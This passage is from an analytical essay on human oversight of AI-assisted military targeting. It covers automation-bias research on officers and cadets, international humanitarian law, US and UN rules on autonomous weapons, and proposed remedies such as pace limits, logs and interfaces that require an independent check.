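Each officer read one of five scenarios about a military technology that used artificial intelligence. Four of them varied whether the decisions involved were tactical (on the battlefield) or strategic (about the overall conduct of a war), and whether humans or machines provided oversight. The fifth mentioned neither factor and served as a baseline. Officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from one to five. Lushenko defines trust as the belief that a technology will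 reliably perform as expected in pursuit of shared goals.

The officers' trust in a machine that makes strategic decisions under machine oversight was 18.8 per cent lower than in the baseline group, and their support was 18.3 per cent lower. When humans oversaw the strategic decisions, trust was 10.5 per cent lower. Of the four arrangements, the officers gave the most support to tactical decisions under machine oversight. Lushenko calls this "minotaur warfare" because the machine is the head and the soldiers are the body. However, the officers' trust in this arrangement was significantly lower than their support for it.

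Lushenko calls this a trust paradox and suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept a way of fighting that goes against their own preferences. He also found that officers trusted these technologies more if they believed that other countries' adoption of them compelled the United States to follow. That fits his interpretation, since someone who fears falling behind has a reason to want a system before being convinced that it works.

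Support without trust may not be contradictory. An officer could doubt that a system will always perform as expected but still support it because she expects it to improve, or because it is the only defence against a fast missile. The difference between the trust and support scores is also hard to interpret, because a rating of three for trust need not mean the same as a three for support. The comparison between scenarios is more reliable because it uses the same question each time. Lushenko says that his sample does not represent the US military as a whole.

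The danger is that an officer may approve a system's output because her service has adopted the system, regardless of her own opinion of it. The survey does not show that officers do this, but it suggests that widespread use of a system in a headquarters is poor evidence that the people there believe in it.

Officers' views also depend on more than reliability. In another study, Lushenko found that their trust depended on a weapon's precision, whether it was lethal, whether a human oversaw it, how well it protected civilians and friendly troops, and how it was regulated. One officer wrote that compliance with international law mattered more to their trust than compliance with US law.

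Members of the public seem to be more uneasy about lethal machines. In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, though not the same nine as Horowitz and Kahn. In every country, people supported fully autonomous lethal force the least, and their support generally fell as automation increased. The strongest predictor of support was a belief that artificial intelligence is generally beneficial. Unexpectedly, people who saw more risk in the technology were also more supportive of its military use, possibly because they thought their country needed it for protection.

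None of these attitudes is a good guide to how a person would respond to a recommendation on screen. In the West Point regression, beliefs about artificial intelligence did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice. An officer can report distrust of algorithms in a survey and still accept their recommendations, or report trust and reject them.

### What a short session leaves out

Cadets in the West Point survey made ten timed decisions and took a median of 12 minutes to finish. An officer in Gaza described doing dozens of checks a day. The survey could not measure how people make these decisions after hundreds of earlier targets have all seemed fine.

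The advice was also wrong half the time, which would be a very high error rate for real software. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. More accurate software could therefore make operators worse at catching its remaining mistakes. An experiment in which the advice is wrong half the time is poorly suited to detecting this effect.

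Researchers use so many wrong recommendations in order to see enough cases of people following them. If the algorithm had been right 95 per cent of the time, about 26 of the cadets' 516 trials would have included wrong advice. At the rate in the regression, the cadets would have followed the wrong advice about twice, which is too few cases to study. A test with a realistic error rate needs many more people or much longer sessions.

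The order of events was also unrealistic, because participants gave their own answer before they saw the recommendation. An analyst using recognition software usually sees the software's box around a truck first. People who have already committed to an answer are probably harder to sway, so the experiment may underestimate automation bias. It also suggests that having operators record their own judgement before seeing the software's recommendation could reduce this bias.

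The West Point study also could not detect errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. Participants always answered before receiving advice, so they could not have been waiting for an alert that never came. Investigators of the Minab strike described an error of this kind, in which staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence.

**Quotas and volume.** Participants in an experiment can refuse strikes without consequences, whereas superiors in Gaza asked officers why they had approved so few targets. An experimenter could imitate this pressure by setting a quota for approvals or by showing participants that they have approved fewer strikes than their colleagues.

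Officers who are sceptical of targeting software can still authorise more strikes with it, because it produces more targets. Shereshevsky thinks this speed is a greater risk than automation bias. He contrasts a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with a system that generates 50 a day. If officers approved 80 per cent of the first and only 40 per cent of the second, they would authorise 80 strikes a year with the human process and 7,300 with the software. An experiment that measured approval per target would still show strong aversion to the software.

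One hypothesis in the West Point study was that the pressures of battle would make members of the military more inclined to trust faulty outputs (Defense One, 2026). A limit of seven or ten seconds creates time pressure, but not the fatigue of repeated night shifts. The cadets were also students with no command to answer to. An operator may doubt a target and still approve it because a general is watching the same video, or because a senior colleague has already agreed. Kahn and colleagues recommend team experiments and studies of older officers and of sergeants, who might behave differently from 22-year-old cadets.

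The cadets received bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course for completing the survey, and nobody would die if they were wrong. It is hard to say how these low stakes affected the results. People might check more carefully when lives depend on it, but they might also become more willing to follow the software, because approving its recommendation is easier to defend than overruling it. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre describes the fear that soldiers who can blame their technology for a mistake will have less incentive to avoid one, which a survey can't test unless its participants could be blamed for their mistakes.

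Participants may also want to look careful. The Israeli project began after press reports about the use of artificial intelligence in Gaza, so many participants presumably knew that critics accused officers of approving strikes without thought. Soldiers who know that a university is studying their decisions have a reason to be stricter with the software than on an ordinary shift.

Armed forces could address much of this in their own exercises. In a live-fire exercise such as Scarlet Dragon, the staff work under their real commanders and use the software they would use in war. The organisers could plant a few false targets among hundreds of real ones, without telling the staff which were false, and count how many the staff caught on the first day and on the fifth.

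## What laws and military rules ask of the operator

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them. The most detailed statement of these duties is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified.

Distinction depends on the operator being able to tell a fighter from a civilian. The protocol requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and, when in doubt, to treat a person as a civilian. The officer in Gaza who listened for a male voice could check the speaker's sex, but he could not tell a militant from a brother who had borrowed the militant's phone.

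Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Someone has to estimate and compare the two, although they have no common unit. Software can estimate how many people are in a house, but it can make the comparison only if someone has already decided how many civilian deaths to accept for a given kind of target, as the Israeli army reportedly did when it allowed 15 for a junior militant. Staff who apply the same number to everyone of the same rank are no longer weighing each attack individually.

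The duty of precaution includes cancelling an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. This requires someone who is still watching and can stop the weapon. A Ukrainian pilot who has lost his video link can do neither, so he has to take all his precautions before he locks on and predict what will happen afterwards. A speaker for Utrecht University told UN talks in September 2026 that precaution and proportionality both presume that attackers can foresee an attack's effects, according to the unofficial machine transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

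How much checking the protocol requires depends on what counts as feasible. Suppose a headquarters has software that produces 5,000 targets a day and enough reviewers to check 1,000 of them properly. Each reviewer has no time for a longer check, but her commanders chose the pace and could have chosen a slower one. It seems reasonable to hold the commanders responsible for that choice, except in emergencies such as a missile attack. The protocol sets no minimum review time or maximum error rate, so an officer can't use it to determine when she has checked enough.

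### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in 2012, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) dates its most recent update to January 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment."

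This is mainly a design requirement. A weapon can meet it by giving the operator an opportunity to use judgement, whether or not she takes that opportunity in a given attack. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, points out that the directive also does not clearly define "appropriate". One reviewer might insist that an officer approve each attack, while another might accept a commander who sets an area and a time limit and then watches.

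The directive is about weapons, so it is unclear whether it applies to targeting software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, Maven might need the same kind of review as a missile. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) also sees a gap in the definitions but thinks an update would be enough.

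On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline fell in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.

Five days after the order, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that spells out what human judgement requires. Under the bill, operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. Controllers must get adequate monitoring data, and the system must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. These requirements are a clear improvement on the word "appropriate", but the records would not necessarily show how long an officer looked at the target. Liang reports that the House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and she thought the Senate text had an uncertain path through Congress.

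### Pressure to change the human role

The Pentagon had already revised its joint targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The newest public edition is still from 2018. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes the revised doctrine's new chapter on the future. In that chapter, the Pentagon envisages a move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that fast-moving wars may require completely autonomous systems.

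The document also warns against relying too much on AI output, and it holds commanders responsible whatever tool they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be true of current systems, and the chapter is about future ones. But if the chapter's predictions come true, commanders will still be responsible, but their task will change from starting attacks to monitoring them, which Patriot crews found hard.

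Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that British officials are considering a similar change and might lift the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official said that "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop". That may be a good reason to make decisions faster, but it doesn't show that removing the human would make them better. An adversary's indifference to civilians also doesn't change Britain's legal duties.

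Anthropic, whose language model Claude has been part of Maven, tried to set the human role through its contract. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Anthropic sued after Trump tried to stop federal agencies from using Claude and Hegseth sought to label the company a supply chain risk. Under a ban on use in fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon could still have decided how carefully officers check Claude's suggestions, and a competitor could have accepted a contract without the ban.

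### The UN experts' text

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Experts from its member states spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), their December draft, describes such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts as autonomous even if a person has set the target's parameters.

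The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and lists ways for states to provide it:

- A person assesses the legal obligations, and the weapon operates under a responsible chain of command.
- Those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
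- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can neutralise itself.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

Most of these requirements describe a person who plans and limits an attack, perhaps without ever seeing the target. That person has to be good at prediction, whereas a commander approving a single strike mainly has to check carefully.

The draft also says states should "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", but it lists no specific measures. Separate provisions call for understandable interfaces and for training in what the weapon can and cannot do. Automation bias can affect only the human decisions around target selection, such as whether to believe the test results, activate the weapon or let it keep running, because nobody intervenes when an autonomous weapon selects a target. The American targeter who kept clicking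 "accept" was using a decision-support system, so these provisions would not cover him unless he was working within a larger system that attacked without human intervention.

Delegates were still arguing about the provisions on bias during the final session, which ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Ukraine wanted to replace "should" with "must", arguing that precautions are a duty. The United States proposed changing another paragraph, and Britain thought the change would clarify how automation bias relates to accountability. The group's chairman later told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on the last day. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries at 128 and noted that the text was not yet public. The adopted wording may therefore differ from the December draft.

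Governments that accepted the text also disagree about what it commits them to. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty calls the text's emphasis on the human role a valuable framework. Turkey told another United Nations meeting that the text's references to control and judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use.

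### Two more years of talks

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules, but Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that the United States, Israel and Russia opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so a few objections can block a proposal.

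The members gave the experts two more years instead. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the participants settled on "develop". In 2028 the experts are to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (A News, 2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, pointing to a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee the month before in which 163 states had called for negotiations. A News reports that before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had named the General Assembly as another possible forum. The Assembly does not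 need consensus, so a treaty that started there could move faster, but the countries that blocked a mandate in Geneva would probably stay out of it.

Existing law still applies in the meantime, and each armed force decides how much control its operators need. The two years matter because some armed forces are reconsidering the human role now and will have bought equipment and trained crews for the new role by 2028.

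### Testing for meaningful human control

Campaigners generally prefer "meaningful human control" to the American phrase, because approval by someone who understood nothing would not count as meaningful control. But "meaningful" is as vague as "appropriate" until someone defines failure. The table divides the standard into five conditions that an observer with access to a headquarters could check.

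| Condition | What the approving officer needs | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Evidence about the target from outside the system's own summary | Ask why this is a target, then trace each reason to its source |
| Time | Enough minutes to examine that evidence at the real workload | Compare logged review times with how long a careful check takes in trials |
| Competence | Knowledge of the system's usual mistakes and of the place under attack | Plant wrong recommendations and count how many the officer catches |
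| Authority to refuse | The power to say no without being punished, while the weapon can still be stopped | Follow what happens to refused targets and to the officers who refused them |
| A record | A log of what the officer saw, when, and what she decided | Ask someone else to reconstruct the decision from the log |

An officer who lacks any of the first four may be unable to make the decision, even if she has plenty of the others. The tactical director in the F-18 accident had the authority to stop the launch but did not realise there would be one. The officers who approved the strike on the school in Minab probably needed a recent picture more than extra time. Nobody can check the first four without a record, though a record doesn't directly improve the decision.

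Members of a staff can meet some of these conditions as a group. For example, the commander doesn't have to recognise a rocket launcher herself if an analyst with separate evidence has recognised it and can object.

Even if an officer passes such a test by catching all 20 wrong recommendations that the testers planted, her true miss rate could be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Someone also has to make a political decision about what miss rate is acceptable, and a fair comparison would include how often officers make mistakes without the software. The conditions would still show when an armed force is nowhere near the standard it claims to meet.

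### A human approver as cover

A human approver who cannot check the target may be worse than none. The law holds people responsible, so an armed force needs a person to approve each strike. If that person cannot check the target, her approval adds little beyond a name on the record. Officials can still truthfully say that a human decided, which may reassure legislators and the public about a system they would otherwise have rejected. If the strike goes wrong, investigators start with her and may never reach whoever set the software's threshold. This makes her a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system she had little control over. Bode and Watts make a related argument about air defence, where decades of practice have made very limited human control seem normal.

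The argument is persuasive about approvals that take a few seconds, so human approval should count for very little until someone shows what the approver could see and do. But it isn't a good reason for armed forces to remove the approver, because even a hurried officer may notice a playground.

Defenders of greater autonomy reply that people can exercise their judgement before an attack. Engineers choose what the software recognises, lawyers and commanders write the rules of engagement, and a commander sets the threshold for an attack and the limit on civilian deaths. They can make these decisions calmly, with advice, weeks before anyone is under fire. The testimony from Gaza supports part of this argument, because the thresholds there probably affected more lives than the seconds operators spent on each name. The UN experts' limits on area, duration and number of attacks also rely on earlier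 judgement.

A decision to attack that is made in advance is only as good as the commander's prediction of the scene. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to attack army trucks on a road. Its software flags 95 per cent of army trucks but also mistakenly flags 2 per cent of civilian ones.

| 200 trucks on the road | Army trucks flagged | Civilian trucks flagged | Civilian share of flagged trucks |
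|---|---|---|---|
| 20 army, 180 civilian | 19 | 3.6 | 16% |
| 2 army, 198 civilian | 1.9 | 4.0 | 68% |

The commander may have approved the attack because she expected the traffic shown in the first row. If most of the army trucks leave before the weapon arrives, two-thirds of the trucks it flags will be civilian, even though the software works as it did in testing. Someone watching the road might notice the change. A short time limit and a small area also help because they give the scene less chance to change.

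Earlier judgement is therefore strongest where the scene is predictable, as with missiles approaching a ship at sea, and weakest on a road or in a town. It also needs to pass the same tests as an approval. The person who set the threshold should have known the error rate at that setting, had time to consider it, been free to choose a stricter threshold, and recorded the reasons for the choice. Few armed forces publish anything about these decisions, so a claim that someone exercised judgement earlier can be as hard to verify as a claim that there was a human in the loop.

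### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has argued that military automation could cause "moral deskilling", in which soldiers lose moral skills much as factory workers lost craft skills to machines. In her view, people acquire moral skills through practice. An officer learns when to hold fire by facing doubtful cases, making a choice and living with the result. If software resolves most of those cases first, the officer may know the rules but still be bad at applying them.

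An analyst could remain excellent at telling a launcher from a farm truck but become worse at weighing whether destroying the launcher is worth the lives of the family living beside it. Hawley described a different loss of skill in Patriot crews, who got too little practice at recognising aircraft.

One objection is that practice at killing does not reliably teach restraint. The Predator crew over Uruzgan faced doubtful cases for hours and resolved most of them in favour of an attack. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because soldiers behave badly when they are frightened or angry. B., the Israeli officer, trusted software over grieving colleagues for a similar reason. Another objection is that new tools create new skills. An officer who learns to question a machine's high-confidence output has learned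 something morally important, and Vallor allows that technology can increase moral skill as well as reduce it.

These objections show that deskilling isn't inevitable, but it could still be happening. To test for it, researchers could give the same difficult cases, without software, to officers who have spent two years accepting or rejecting machine nominations and to similar officers who have not. They would compare the officers' reasons as well as the number of attacks they approved, since refusing every attack would not show good judgement. The Senate committee's bill would have the Pentagon assess how artificial intelligence affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills". That study could provide some of this evidence if the Pentagon counts knowing when to hold fire as one of those skills.

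### Proposed remedies

Training is the easiest remedy to agree on. The UN draft includes it, and the West Point results give it some support, but the Patriot crews' later tests suggest that training alone is not enough.

The EU's AI Act, a civilian law, requires the providers of high-risk systems to enable awareness of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that this focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A lecture on automation bias makes little difference to an officer who then has 17 seconds for each target.

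Guidance also needs people to explain and apply it. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 artificial intelligence projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's guidelines on responsible use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). If nobody measures a system's accuracy, its operator can't allow for a drop in it. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its 10 authorized posts. The 10 projects surveyed are too few to represent all 300, and some were at an early stage.

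**Incident reporting** would supply evidence that is now almost entirely missing. The UN draft requires states to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law. This would exclude a case in which a crew almost fired on a friendly aircraft, because a near miss breaks no law. The Senate bill is better here because its repository would include failures, near misses and unintended behaviour. Crews may not report their own mistakes if they expect a reprimand, so a repository would need some protection for crews who report them.

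Utrecht University's speaker proposed that states keep operational logs detailed enough to review how a weapon functioned. If the logs also recorded what the operator had on screen, how long she had it open and what she decided, investigators could tell whether a mistake came from the system's recommendation or from her review of it. The military would have good reasons to keep these logs secret, but an inspector with clearance could still publish error rates.

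**Limits on pace** are the only remedy here that would guarantee reviewers enough time for a proper check. Suppose ten reviewers each work ten hours a day and a proper check takes 15 minutes. Together they can check 400 targets a day. If the software nominates 1,000, the commander has to find more reviewers or leave 600 alone. She will want software to rank the nominations, and somebody will then have to check the ranking. Some of the 600 may be launchers that fire again the next day, so a limit has a real military disadvantage. An exception for incoming missiles seems unavoidable, and commanders would be tempted to stretch it.

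**Interfaces that require an independent check** look more promising than warnings because they change what the officer does. The program could keep the approval button locked until she had opened a recent, dated picture from outside the targeting database. It could also prompt her for her own assessment before showing the software's. Some targeting experts hope to add automatic comparisons with public sources such as Google Maps, which would flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a comparison might have revealed the school at Minab.

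Each automatic check gives staff another reason to assume that someone or something else has caught the mistake. An officer in a hurry can open and close a picture without looking at it, and the log will still show that she complied. Armed forces that adopt these interfaces would need to keep planting false targets after the exercises end, with a safeguard that stops any real weapon from firing at them.
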